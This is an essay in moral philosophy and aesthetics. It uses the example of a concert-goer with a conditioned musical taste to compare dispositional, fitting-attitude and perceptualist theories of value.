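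Jesse Prinz, in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), is much less demanding about C. He explains right and wrong by people's sentiments, which he takes to be lasting dispositions to have certain emotions. Someone who disapproves of stealing tends to be angry when others steal and to feel guilty if she steals herself. What is wrong for a person depends on her sentiments, most of which she acquired from her culture, partly through reward and punishment in childhood. Since cultures instil different sentiments, different moral truths hold for their members. If Ann comes from a culture that abhors cannibalism and Beth from one that approves of it, each can be right about it relative to her own culture.

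In the concert example, S is people with the woman's musical upbringing, and her childhood does not count against her. The praise is how she acquired a musical sensibility at all, and Prinz would not expect to find an untrained one. Her delight could still mislead her if it came from the wine at the interval, because then it would not express a lasting sentiment. Even if it does express one, it shows only that the performance was good by the standards of people brought up as she was.

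Moore's objection about disagreement then applies again, this time to the woman and listeners from other musical cultures. In *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, Dreier (2009) discusses this problem for views on which the content of certain words depends on the context of use. He argues that the two best-known alternatives promise to solve the problem but also fail.

### If everyone's feelings changed

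A disposition to affect someone depends on both the thing and the person. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis gives the example of himself and a yellow disc. They are disposed so that bringing them together would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. We can ascribe this disposition to the disc or to him, so a change in either could end it. If goodness is a disposition of this kind, it seems that we could make a performance good by changing only the audience.

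Suppose a government has every nursery in the country hand out sweets whenever a recording of out-of-tune cello playing comes on. Two generations later, everyone loves the sound. They are attentive and experienced, they have compared many out-of-tune performances, and they want to go on loving the sound. If S means "whoever is alive at the time", this view implies that the government has made out-of-tune playing good, and that it could presumably make cruelty good in the same way.

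Prinz can accept much of this, since he thinks values have always come about in some such way. Most dispositionalists would rather avoid it, and they can by taking S to be people as they actually are now. Whether out-of-tune playing would be good in the future country then depends on how it would strike us under conditions C, and the feelings of the people who live there don't matter. The same move is attractive for colour. If a virus altered everyone's eyes so that ripe tomatoes looked grey, most of us would say that tomatoes were still red and that people could no longer see their colour.

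But the people in the future country can argue the same way. By "good" they would mean what delights people as *they* actually are, and they could truthfully say that out-of-tune playing is good and that their grandparents couldn't hear it. Neither generation is mistaken or has any reason to defer to the other. We avoid saying that the sweets would change what is good, but only by using "good" to mean whatever suits people with our dispositions.

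Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort". He thinks that fixing the subjects makes this worry harder to express without getting rid of it.

Fixing S also preserves the effects of any conditioning that has already taken place. If our own grandparents were given the sweets, the taste we inherited is part of the standard. The woman is worried about past conditioning, so a rule against changing people's feelings in future doesn't help her. She needs a way to tell which feelings conditioning has distorted.

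### Brandt's filter for conditioning

Richard Brandt proposed one set of conditions in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody praises or threatens her or tells her what she ought to want, so any change in her desires is meant to come from the facts alone.

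Brandt expected vividly representing the facts to weaken an adult's badly formed desires in a way similar to what psychologists call extinction. If a child comes to like a sound because sweets follow it, the liking should tend to fade when the sound keeps coming without the sweets. Brandt had in mind desires that depend on false beliefs, desires picked up from the attitudes of parents and others without any experience of the thing itself, desires generalised from one untypical case, and desires exaggerated by being deprived of something in childhood.

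Whenever she looks forward to a cello recital, the woman could remind herself that the adults who praised her will not be there and that nobody will think better of her for enjoying it. She could also picture the evening in detail. If her eagerness fades over the months, it probably depended on the praise. If it survives, it has passed Brandt's test, even if praise started it. This seems a sensible way to assess a taste with a suspicious history, because the result depends on what sustains the taste now rather than on how it began.

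The citizens who grew up with the sweets could go through Brandt's process too, and perhaps they would lose their love of out-of-tune playing. If so, his test would remove the unwelcome result through C, and we would not have to fix S in our own favour. But this depends on how conditioned feelings behave, and some may be very hard to remove. Brandt accepted that a desire which survives the process counts as rational, however it began. A conditioned desire would therefore pass his test if the conditioning had been thorough enough.

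The test may also remove feelings that nothing was wrong with. Makers of cello strings traditionally used sheep's gut. A listener who vividly pictured the slaughterhouse before every concert might end up feeling sick at the sound of a cello, but that would hardly show that cello music had been bad all along. Yet the slaughterhouse counts as relevant for Brandt, because a fact is relevant if having it in mind would make a difference to the desire, and this one would. If we object that it is the wrong sort of fact to judge music by, we are relying on a view about what makes music good, which the test was supposed to give us.

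### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch turned this kind of suspicion into a general challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He asked why, if our responses make things good, we should prefer the responses we would have under special conditions to the ones we actually have.

He compares idealisation to looking after a watch. I charge the battery because I want the watch to show the right time, and the time does not depend on my watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and I would have no such reason to charge it. Similarly, it makes sense to rid a critic of prejudice if we want him to detect how good a performance is, but it is harder to see the point if his verdict makes the performance good.

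Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out the dilemma Enoch thinks subjectivists face. They have a natural reason to appeal to actual desires, but doing so gives hopeless results, as when a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but the marriage would be miserable. Idealised desires give better results, but according to Enoch, subjectivists have no reason of their own to appeal to them. Better results aren't reason enough, because many different theories could produce the same list of good things. Nor does it help that we ordinarily try to imagine an option more fully before trusting our desire for it. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

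Enoch exempts theories that openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value. Sobel points out that this exemption considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion, because Lewis and Brandt both offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel also has a more direct answer. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we would let her rinse her mouth between tastings, make sure she was equally hungry for each flavour, and vary the order in case her toothpaste had affected the first one. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what it is like to eat each flavour. We could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody could steer it towards an answer they had already chosen. None of this requires anyone to think that one flavour is best independently of what people like. Sobel says that information plays the same role in his theory. A desire based on a false picture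 of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option.

This is a good reply for the cases he has in mind, which concern what is good for a person. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage that she would not get. But the reply does not obviously help with the concert-goer, who heard every note of the performance and has no false picture of it. Her brother's story suggests that something is wrong with how she came to enjoy such sounds, and Sobel's reason for correcting false pictures does not apply to that. Enoch repeated the challenge in a rejoinder called *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

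Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, also thinks Sobel's answer has a limited scope, and he offers a broader one based on Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate feelings end up badly off by their own standards, with garish wallpaper, broken marriages and neighbours who don't trust them. They therefore learn to discount some feelings and to defer to people whose qualities suit the problem at hand. We do well to consult someone informed and impartial to avoid conflict, and a critic with Hume's marks to avoid boredom. On this account, we idealise because it solves problems we already want to solve, and we need not assume any value beyond our responses.

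Kauppinen's answer gives the woman a reason to care about prejudice. If she trusts a delight that any cello would have caused, she may spend her evenings at dull recitals and grow tired of them. But if she would never grow tired of them, her conditioned delight causes her no trouble, and Kauppinen gives her no obvious reason to discount it. A subjectivist may be content with that, but a realist will object that the performances she enjoys are still bad.

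### Johnston's two objections

Johnston thinks dispositional theories fail even if their defenders can justify the conditions they choose. He raises one objection that is close to a proof and another about how we use words like "beautiful".

Suppose a dispositionalist says that a landscape is ethereally beautiful if it is disposed to appear ethereally beautiful to us. Johnston asks what this appearance consists in. If it is the presentation of the landscape's beauty, then the beauty is a disposition to present that very beauty, and the property would have to be one of its own parts.

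The dispositionalist might say that we encounter the beauty only under a certain mode of presentation, M, where a mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" are two ways of thinking of Venus. Johnston replies by arranging properties in levels. Properties that involve no modes of presentation are at the lowest level. A mode of presentation is at the same level as the property it presents, and any property built out of modes of presentation is at least one level above them. Since M presents the beauty, it must be at the same level as the beauty. But the beauty is supposed to be a disposition to put us in touch with M, so it must also be above M. It can't be both, and adding more modes of presentation does not help.

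Johnston acknowledges that he would have to defend this picture of levels at some length. Some properties seem not to fit it. Perhaps nobody can offer goods for sale, for example, without thinking that he is doing so, in which case the property of offering goods for sale seems to involve a way of thinking about that very property. Johnston answers that what is required for having a property need not be part of the property.

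Even if the argument works, it applies only when the response R is an appearance of goodness or beauty, so a dispositionalist can avoid it by choosing a different R. Johnston grants that nothing is incoherent about a disposition to produce a feeling, such as pleasure, that presents no further quality. Hume's true judges feel pleasure, and Lewis's subjects want to want something, so neither version need be circular in this way. But on these versions the woman's delight does not show her the goodness of the performance, and is more like a rash from which a doctor infers an allergy.

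Johnston's other objection is to this fallback. If beauty is only a power to cause a pleasant state, it is the same kind of property as being pleasantly hallucinogenic. Suppose hemlock tea gave you pleasant hallucinations but had no such effect on anyone else. It would be silly to say that the others should be having them, or that they would if they paid closer attention to the tea. You would conclude that the tea is pleasantly hallucinogenic for you. But if others are unmoved by a landscape that you find ethereally beautiful, you will try to get them to see its beauty. If you fail, you may decide that they are blind to it, or that you were being sentimental and the landscape was never beautiful. Johnston thinks you cannot just say that it is beautiful *for you*, because that conflicts with the concept of beauty.

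He adds that claims about dispositions are guesses about psychology, for which an ordinary listener has very little evidence. Someone who hears Yo-Yo Ma and judges his tone ravishing is making a judgment about the sound, much as she would if she noticed that he was playing without vibrato. She is not guessing how the sound would affect other people.

In *What's really disgusting*, Carman defends dispositionalism against Johnston, arguing that it is coherent and can explain the authority feelings have over what we do. A dispositionalist has a fairly good answer about the hemlock tea, because the formula contains C and S. If the neighbour was bored by the cellist, the woman can suppose that he was tired, had never heard the piece before, or didn't know what to listen for. In each case C wasn't met, which explains why it makes sense for her to urge him to listen again. Nothing comparable applies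 to the tea, which takes no practice or good sense to appreciate. As for psychological guesswork, people called things fragile long before anyone analysed fragility as a disposition. Similarly, a theory of what goodness is need not describe what a listener is thinking when she calls something good.

But the neighbour may have all of Hume's marks, listen again with full attention and still be bored. Kauppinen, following Hume, says that aesthetics may have more than one ideal point of view, and that aesthetic words are then tacitly relative to one of them. The woman would have to say that the performance is good for listeners of her type, which is very close to the phrase that Johnston finds absurd. Perhaps it is less absurd than he thinks, since people do say such things about Ovid and Tacitus. But when she tells her neighbour to listen again, she thinks that he would be right to enjoy the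 performance, and does not seem to be merely predicting that he will.

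## Value as what deserves a feeling

When the woman tells her bored neighbour that he would be right to enjoy the performance, she seems to mean that it deserves enjoyment. Fitting-attitude theorists build an account of value on this idea. They call a feeling fitting when its object merits it, as a dangerous dog merits fear, and their formula for admiration is:

x is admirable if and only if admiration of x is fitting.

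Hardly anyone disputes the formula, since "admirable" seems to mean little more than "worthy of admiration". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, fitting-attitude theorists add that a performance is admirable because admiration of it is fitting, and not the other way round. Some extend this to goodness in general, and hold that a thing is good because it is fitting to desire or value it.

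Dispositional theorists also explain value through human responses, but they ask what would cause a response, not what merits one. Daniel Jacobson uses the example of humour to illustrate the difference in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*. If being funny were just the power to amuse normal people in normal conditions, such people could never be wrong to laugh. On a fitting-attitude theory they can be wrong, because someone who calls a joke funny is endorsing amusement at it, not predicting it. Similarly, even if everyone loves out-of-tune cello playing in the country where nurseries hand out sweets with it, the playing may not deserve their love.

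This order of explanation seems backwards to many people, who think we should approve of an innocent pleasure because pleasure is good. Jacobson admits that this is plausible when we consider only pleasure, but asks what common feature makes pleasure, beauty, friendship and knowledge all good. Perhaps it is only that human beings, given their nature, have reason to want or admire them. It would not be fitting for rational wolves who lived alone to want the friendship of other wolves.

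Krister Bykvist describes a harder case, a world with happy egrets but no creature able to value anything. The egrets' pleasure seems good, although nobody there could fittingly value it. The usual reply is that it is fitting for us to value it from our world. The shameful and the funny don't seem to raise this problem, since it is hard to imagine anything being shameful in a world where nobody could feel shame. The theory may therefore be true of some values and false of others.

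### Brentano, McDowell and Wiggins

Franz Brentano gave an early version of this view in 1889, when he wrote that the good is "that which can be loved with a love that is correct". By "love" he meant every kind of wanting and favouring, and by "hate" every kind of aversion. He modelled correct love on correct judgment, and thought that we sometimes experience a love as correct. He thought that if another species liked flavours we find disgusting, we would call it a difference of taste, but that if its members loved error for its own sake and hated insight, we would regard their feelings as perverse.

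Brentano thus gave a standard by which feelings can be incorrect. But a feeling that someone acquired through years of praise may also seem correct to her, as the woman's admiration does.

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell compared value to colour. He accepted that admiration, like the experience of red, presents its object as having a property that we can understand only by reference to a sensibility like ours. But he argued that an admirable thing merits admiration, whereas a red thing merely causes an experience of red.

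McDowell used danger and fear to bring out the difference. When we explain a walker's fear of a charging bull by saying that the bull is dangerous, we name a cause and also show that her fear makes sense. If she is just as afraid of a calf behind a fence, we may find a cause, such as a childhood accident, but we explain her fear as a defective case of something that usually makes sense. By contrast, we don't ask whether a tomato deserves to look red. The brother's story about the praise troubles the woman because it explains her delight the way the accident explains the fear of the calf.

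People disagree about value far more than about colour. McDowell accepted this, but thought it helped his case. Because people can always dispute whether something merits a response, they can criticise their own responses, and no response becomes correct just because everyone has it.

In *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), David Wiggins paired value properties with responses, such as the funny with amusement, and held that neither comes first. Our reactions group together things that share no physical description. As people argue about what belongs in the group, they refine both the property and the response. Anger, for example, can develop into resentment, which people feel only about wrongs. A child might at first like any fast, loud playing and, after years of talk about particular performances, come to admire a restraint she could not have noticed before. If the woman's upbringing worked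 like that, it taught her to hear something as well as to like it.

### Rational sentimentalism

Justin D'Arms and Jacobson have developed a more limited theory over more than two decades, and set it out in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). They try to explain what they call the sentimental values, which include the funny, the disgusting and the shameful, but not goodness in general or moral rightness. The sentimental values depend on emotions, but something is shameful if it makes shame fitting, not if it merely causes shame.

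The theory rests on what D'Arms and Jacobson call natural emotions. As Olson (2023) reports in a review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, their provisional list is amusement, anger, contempt, disgust, envy, fear, guilt, jealousy, joy, pity, regret, shame and sorrow. They think people in every culture have these emotions, and that each is a real psychological kind, unified by a characteristic goal and by urgent, direct ways of pursuing it. The goal of fear, for instance, is to avoid a threat, which a frightened person may try to do by fleeing, freezing, or kicking and shouting.

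Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, works out when an emotion fits in three steps. Yao first uses psychology to find out what usually sets the emotion off, what it feels like and what it moves people to do. Yao then interprets these findings, with help from literature and philosophy, to decide how the emotion appraises its object. Anger, Yao concludes, appraises something as an offence, so it fits when there has been one. The third step is to decide what counts as an offence, using ordinary ethical argument. Two people can therefore agree about what anger is but disagree about whether a late reply to a letter deserves it.

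On this view, fittingness is relative to human sensibility because its standards come from emotions that humans share. A rational creature with no capacity for shame would have no reason to be ashamed, and would not be missing a fact about the universe. But the standards do not vary from person to person. A man with a shameful trait has a reason to be ashamed of it even if he is not disposed to be, and also a reason to conceal it, as shame moves people to do.

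D'Arms and Jacobson argue that natural emotions give people reasons, rather than mere urges, because these emotions express concerns that are deep and wide. A concern is deep if getting rid of it would be impossible or require great sacrifice, and wide if it shows up in many other commitments and tendencies. For example, people care about what others do to them and why, and they would still care in many ways even if they lost their tendency to get angry.

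Olson objects that hostility to outsiders may also be deep and wide, yet few would say that it gives us reasons. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can undermine some universal human tendencies, but Olson asks why it could not also undermine anger and the desire for retaliation. Yao thinks it is a fallacy to move from what people can't help caring about to what they have reason to care about. In her view, someone who sincerely wonders whether a concern of hers is justified will hardly be satisfied to learn that she is stuck with it. She suggests a more modest reading, on which a moral theory should not require what human beings could never do. That reading is sensible, but it gives us more reason to tolerate our feelings than to trust them.

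In *The alchemists* (2025), Oded Na'aman doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can both ground values in facts about human sentiments and treat those values as fundamental. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning the response itself. Fear seems the easiest case for this challenge, since we can apparently explain danger as a serious chance of harm, which an engineer could calculate without feeling afraid.

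The list is also less helpful for understanding feelings of goodness because only amusement and joy are clearly pleasant, and admiration is missing. D'Arms and Jacobson admit that it is hard to identify a goal for joy. The general formula is therefore more useful to the concert-goer than their detailed theory, though she can still use their way of separating what an emotion is from when it fits.

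### A verdict that reasons can overturn

On a fitting-attitude account, when the woman admires the phrasing, she treats it as deserving admiration. Her admiration is something like a provisional judgment, which she may later find reasons to reverse.

Unlike the dispositional formula, this one never makes her feeling proof that the performance was good, because whether a performance merits admiration does not depend by definition on who admires it. Her admiration and her neighbour's boredom each count as evidence only if they pass the likelihood test.

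Her brother's story is still at most an undercutting defeater. If a boy's parents paid him to become afraid of snakes, his fear of a viper would be fitting anyway, because the viper is venomous.

She can also consider what her feeling is about. If she can point to the way the cellist held back before the climax, she has a reason for admiration that doesn't involve her childhood. Jacobson's discussion of deliciousness suggests why her feeling still matters as evidence, alongside such features of the playing. Salt helps to make a dish delicious, but the right amount depends on the other flavours, so we can't replace tasting with a list of ingredients. Holding back may likewise be a merit in one piece and a fault in another, and the woman may need her feeling to judge which it is.

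### The demon and the envied friend

Many fitting-attitude theorists explain fittingness in terms of reasons, so that a thing is admirable if there is sufficient reason to admire it. Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. We can adapt his example so that the demon will torture you unless you admire *him*.

The threat seems to give you a strong reason to admire the demon, and you may have no equally strong reason not to. You therefore have sufficient reason to admire him, so the theory implies that he is admirable. But he is a torturer, and his threat doesn't make him admirable. If he instead threatened to torture anyone who admired a great cellist, we would all have sufficient reason not to admire her, even though she played just as well as before. This is the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. The praise in the woman's childhood was a mild version of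 the demon's threat, because it gave her a reason to enjoy the cello that was unrelated to how well anyone played.

D'Arms and Jacobson have a subtler example, which Todd (2012) quotes in *Fitting Attitudes And Essentially Contestable Concepts*. You have a rich, generous and touchy friend who will stop being generous if he suspects that you envy him. That is a good reason not to envy him, and you might also think it unkind to be pained by a friend's good fortune. But neither reason affects whether his possessions are enviable, so your envy could be unkind and still fit. If you conclude that a feeling doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it, you commit what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy. It is also a mistake to conclude that a feeling fits because it is admirable to feel it. If a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own, we may admire him for feeling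 guilty, although D'Arms and Jacobson think his guilt does not fit.

Some reasons are harder to classify. Berys Gaut describes a comedy full of hilarious jokes so cruel that the audience sits in silence, believing it would be wrong to be amused. Gaut thinks cruelty always makes a joke less funny. Others, including Jacobson, think it may make it wrong to laugh without making the joke less funny. This case is harder than the demon's because the cruelty is part of the joke, whereas the demon's threat is clearly not a merit of the mud.

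One proposed solution is that the threat is a reason to want to admire the demon, or to get yourself to admire him, but not a reason to admire him. You can't admire him simply because of his threat, though hypnosis might get you to. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for enjoying a sonata can't enjoy it for the sake of the praise, though the praise may gradually bring her to enjoy it.

This solution relies on the principle that something is a reason for an attitude only if you could have the attitude for that reason. Mark Schroeder's example of Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones, counts against this principle. If there is a surprise party for Nate next door, that seems to be a reason for him to want to go. But he can't want to go for that reason, because finding out about the party would ruin it. The cruel joke is also a problem, because anger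 at its cruelty can stop you from being amused without any effort on your part. The cruelty would then pass as a genuine reason not to be amused, even if the joke is very funny.

Derek Parfit and others distinguished facts about the object from facts about the state of mind. The mud's foul taste is a fact about the mud, while the reward for desiring it is a fact about the desire. But the demon's threat to torture you if you don't admire him is a fact about the demon, and it doesn't make him admirable. Another suggestion is that reasons of the right kind bear on whether the feeling represents its object accurately, which the threat does not. However, if admiration represents its object as admirable, this explains the admirable in terms of itself.

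Partly because of these failures, several philosophers now treat fittingness as more basic than reasons. They say the demon's threat may give you every reason to admire him but does not make him worthy of admiration. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, argues that fittingness belongs to a category separate from goodness and badness and from what is required or forbidden. Ó Maonaile (2025), in *Fittingness and Other Normative Categories*, argues that neither value nor the balance of reasons can explain fittingness. This approach handles the demon well, since almost everyone agrees that his threat is irrelevant to his merits. It helps less with the cruel joke, because people disagree about what is relevant to the joke's merits.

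D'Arms and Jacobson use the psychology of each emotion to decide which reasons bear on whether it is fitting. Guilt moves people to make amends and shame moves them to hide, which may be why being blameless makes guilt unfitting but not shame. In their example, Ben is ashamed that his parents were poor immigrants, and a friend tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this is the wrong kind of reason because it doesn't bear on whether his shame is accurate. Yao replies that the friend may be making a point about fit. The friend may mean that someone with the right values, whose self-esteem depended only on what he was responsible for, would see the situation accurately and find nothing in it to be ashamed of. That claim could be false, but it bears on whether Ben's shame is accurate. If Yao is right, we can't use psychology to sort the reasons before we argue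 about values.

### Judging whether a feeling fits

In *Value and the regulation of the sentiments*, D'Arms argues that treating the funny or the shameful as values requires us to regulate our feelings according to whether they fit their objects. He recognises that this is hard, because these feelings come in short bouts and may not obey our judgments. Still, people have several ways of checking whether a feeling fits.

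The most direct way to defend a feeling is to point to features of its object. Kevin Mulligan, in *From Appropriate Emotions to Values* (1998), describes Sam, who sees a large, salivating dog running towards him with its teeth bared. Sam can defend his fear by mentioning the teeth and the speed, without calling the dog dangerous. A small dog on a leash in the distance would not support his fear in the same way. Mulligan thinks that emotions are appropriate primarily to natural features like these, and that being valuable is just a matter of certain emotions being appropriate. The woman can defend her admiration similarly, by playing her neighbour the bars where the cellist held back.

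She can test whether she is really responding to those features by comparing cases. If another cellist held back in the same place and did not move her, she should look for a difference between the two performances. If she finds none, she has reason to revise one of her reactions. Imagined cases can help too. To find out whether a cruel joke is funny, Jacobson suggests asking whether you would have seen the humour if you had disliked the victim. If so, the joke is funny by your own standards, and anger kept you from seeing that. The woman might ask whether she would have admired the same phrasing on an instrument that nobody had praised her for enjoying.

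Other people can notice what she has missed. Their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because most people can be amused by something that isn't funny, and someone with an unusual sense of humour may be the better judge. But the woman and her neighbour both know what admiration is, and they disagree about whether the performance merits it. Simple subjectivism had trouble allowing for this disagreement, but a fitting-attitude theorist can allow for it even if the two listeners have very different standards.

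Sometimes a feeling persists against one's judgment. Many people who are afraid of flying know that a car crash is more likely than a plane crash, and they are still afraid. D'Arms and Jacobson use such cases against the view that an emotion contains a judgment, which would imply that these passengers contradict themselves. The cases also show that a feeling's strength and persistence are poor guides to whether it fits. If the woman hears a recording, decides that the playing was careless, and is still thrilled by it, her thrill may be like the passenger's fear. But she should listen again before dismissing it, in case she missed something, because she has no evidence as decisive as the passenger's accident statistics.

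These methods can make someone's feelings more consistent and better informed, but it is less clear why the methods should lead to feelings that fit. Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson don't make clear how we can reach justified conclusions about fit. If the woman's whole family learned to love the cello in the same way, she could compare cases and consult all her relatives without finding the mistake.

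### Is "fitting" just another word for "good"?

In 1939, W. D. Ross argued that A. C. Ewing's version of the theory was circular. Admiration, he said, is an emotion accompanied by the thought that its object is good. Calling something good because it is worthy of admiration would then mean calling it good because it is worthy of being thought good, which explains nothing. Ewing replied that people can admire something by thinking only about the features that make it good, such as courage or wit, without also thinking that it is good. D'Arms and Jacobson can give a similar reply about fear, which they identify by what it moves people to do. The reply is weakest for approval, because it is hard to say what approving of something is apart from thinking it good.

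A fitting feeling is not the same as a feeling that is good to have. If it were, explaining value in terms of fitting feelings would only explain one kind of goodness by another. It would be very good for you to admire the demon, since it would save you from torture, but admiration doesn't fit him. Boredom fits a boring lecture and envy fits an enviable house, but there seems to be nothing especially good about feeling either. Still, "fitting" expresses a standard that a feeling can meet or fail, and nobody has shown how to state that standard in purely descriptive terms.

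Wiggins accepted that his account was circular but denied that this made it useless. He wanted to clarify value by showing how it is connected to our sentiments, not to define it in other terms. We can explain "debtor" and "creditor" only in terms of each other, yet someone who learns both explanations learns something about lending. Similarly, linking wrongness to resentment helps explain why believing that someone has wronged us tends to move us, even if we can't explain resentment without mentioning wrongs. Jacobson thinks this defence works for some pairs of concepts but not others. He doubts that anyone learns much about the funny from being told that it merits amusement if amusement is then explained as finding something funny.

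Todd argues that the examples are circular. We use the demon to show that some reasons are of the wrong kind, but this already assumes that the demon is not admirable, which the theory was supposed to determine. He thinks this matters most for values whose application is always open to dispute. If we assume nothing about the demon, and someone really could admire him because of the threat, Todd sees no reason why the demon could not be admirable relative to that person. Most people will see this as a reason to keep the assumption, but Todd is right that we rely on judgments about what is admirable when we decide which reasons count.

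This would not trouble McDowell. As Yao explains, he thinks we can justify an ethical concept only by using other ethical concepts. He imagines a society where all moral talk is manipulation and a woman who wants to make a sincere moral claim has no language for it. She lacks a practice of giving and weighing reasons, which a theory of what values are ultimately made of would not supply.

The concert-goer does have such a practice, and can use it to argue about whether the cellist deserved her admiration. A realist can make the same arguments, citing the same bars of the recording. He only has to add that admiration fits the phrasing because the phrasing was already good, and that by admiring it she may have noticed that it was good.

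## Emotions as perceptions of value

If the cellist's phrasing was good before anyone admired it, the woman's admiration may have let her perceive that goodness, roughly as her ears let her perceive its pitch. Perceptualists think emotions work in something like this way, and the realists among them add that the phrasing was good whether or not anyone admired it.

Johnston, who rejects projection, holds a realist view of this kind. His main subject is affect, his term for being attracted or repelled by something. He thinks emotions such as fear and pride usually arise after a person has already felt this attraction or repulsion. He also thinks people need affect to make out exactly how a tune is charming or a speech is banal. As chair of his department he read many letters of recommendation, and he noticed that a letter full of things any admirer might say suggests that its author was never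 really taken with the candidate. A true admirer mentions details, sometimes including small flaws, because she has looked closely at the candidate.

### The urge to turn doorknobs

Johnston's main argument concerns what he calls the authority of affect. Affect moves people to act, as habits and compulsions do. Johnston thinks it differs from them because it also makes a person's desire or action intelligible to her, so that she feels no need to ask why she wants what she wants.

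He compares this with perception. Suppose a man suddenly acquires detailed convictions about what is happening in the next room, without seeming to see or hear anything. Even if the convictions are all true, they will baffle him until he has checked many of them. Someone who hears the same events through the wall would not be baffled, because his hearing has put him in touch with them.

A desire can be baffling in the same way. In an example Johnston adapts from Warren Quinn, a man has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise. He doesn't want to open any doors and has no interest in how the knobs feel in his hand. He may turn many knobs because of the urge, but he can't make sense of what he is doing. Johnston explains this by saying that nothing about turning knobs appeals to the man. Projectivists, who think the world contains no value that he could fail to perceive, need a different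 explanation.

Projectivists might say that the man with the urge to turn knobs is baffled because he doesn't judge it worthwhile. But people often understand why they act against their judgment. Johnston imagines that he wants to put on weight and judges that he should eat his fifth protein bar of the day, but finds the taste so unappealing that he can't bring himself to do it. He knows why he isn't eating. A projectivist could reply that the man with the urge is worse off, since he sees nothing good at all in turning knobs. So Johnston also imagines forcing the bar down. He judges that eating it is good in at least one respect, but he may still wonder why he is doing it.

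His example of a lecturer makes the point better. A professor is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time. Halfway through the semester, he begins to hear his own words as if overhearing a stranger in a bus station. The students are enjoying the lecture, and he still believes that the course is good for them and judges that he ought to go on. But he no longer finds anything in the lecture that makes sense of giving it, and he gets to the end by willpower.

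Pleasure doesn't seem to supply what is missing either. If the urge to turn knobs were also painful to resist and pleasant to satisfy, the man would have a reason to get rid of the discomfort. But Johnston thinks the man would still find the urge absurd, and imagines that people with a compulsion to wash their hands feel the same way about theirs. Similarly, a starving man who wolfs down whatever cakes he can find gets great relief but may still feel slightly ridiculous. People who eat something because it tastes good don't usually feel this way.

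Another suggestion, associated with Harry Frankfurt, is that the man does not want to have his urge. Lewis similarly held that to value something is to want to want it. Johnston describes a man who is ruining his life with online chess and wishes he didn't want to play. Playing still makes sense to him because he finds chess fascinating. A professor with mild Tourette syndrome has an urge to shout obscenities in department meetings, and comes to be glad of it because it gives him a reputation as someone not to be messed with. He now wants to have the urge, but each outburst still comes over him like an automatism. Wanting to want something is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of intelligibility Johnston has in mind.

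Johnston also contrasts the urge to turn knobs with the revulsion people feel at damaging a living body, which makes many experienced target-shooters wince and miss when they first aim at an animal. If the man's urge to turn knobs began to fade, he would have no reason to sustain the urge. But someone who felt her revulsion fading would have a reason to try to restore it, because she took it to be a response to something bad about the injury. Johnston thinks projectivists have to treat the urge and the revulsion as the same sort of psychological force, except that one prompts action and the other inhibits it.

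Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replied that Johnston had not convincingly shown that projectivists and dispositionalists can't explain all this equally well. A projectivist might begin by arguing that the man at the door would stop being baffled if turning knobs *seemed* wonderful to him, even if it weren't. Johnston himself says that a completely corrupt person might become happily absorbed in running a concentration camp. That person's work presumably makes sense to him too, though it contains nothing good for his absorption to reveal.

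Johnston could answer that false appearances of value get their authority from true ones, as mirages do from real lakes, but that would be a further argument. The examples make a good case that being drawn to something involves its seeming good, and that this differs from judging it good, enjoying it or wanting to want it. They don't show that things that seem good in this way usually are good.

### Tasting and gardening

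Johnston also explains how affect could give people knowledge. When a man sips calvados, attends to its astringency and judges that it is astringent in just that way, he doesn't infer this from anything else. The astringency is what Johnston calls a truthmaker, something whose existence guarantees that the judgment is true. Since the man forms his judgment out of his awareness of the astringency, it can't be false.

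Some truthmakers are hard to sense without training. A person who doesn't know the rules of poker can't see that someone is bluffing, although everything he would need to see is in front of him. A chess master may simply see a stalemate that a beginner has to work out move by move. Johnston thinks caring about something refines the senses in a similar way, by directing attention. He thinks a chess master who stopped caring about chess would eventually see less on the board. In his example, a gardener imagines cherry laurels next to her rhododendrons and recoils from the clash. If she judges that the combination would be garish, and she is right, her judgment comes from the thing that makes it true.

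But she might recoil in the same way if she were merely prejudiced against laurels. Johnston accepts that affect often distorts what people notice. Anxiety can narrow attention, and an ashamed person may hear a slighting tone when there is none. He thinks that in a good case the gardener starts with a general interest in how gardens look and feels revulsion only when she attends closely to this one, whereas a snob starts with the revulsion and looks for something to justify it. He also says that people should test a feeling by further experience before they base a large decision on it. Our considered beliefs about what is good sum up many such tests, so they usually have authority over a single feeling.

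This is sensible, but it shifts the evidence from the woman's delight at one concert to her whole history of being delighted and later learning whether she was right. Perceptualists after Johnston have mostly made claims about the single feeling.

### What an emotion is supposed to justify

In *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem*, Carter distinguishes the claim that emotions are perceptual experiences of value from the claim that an emotion gives a person immediate but defeasible justification for a belief about value. Perceptualists tend to make both claims together, but someone could accept that fear is a perception of danger and still think it too poor a perception to justify anything.

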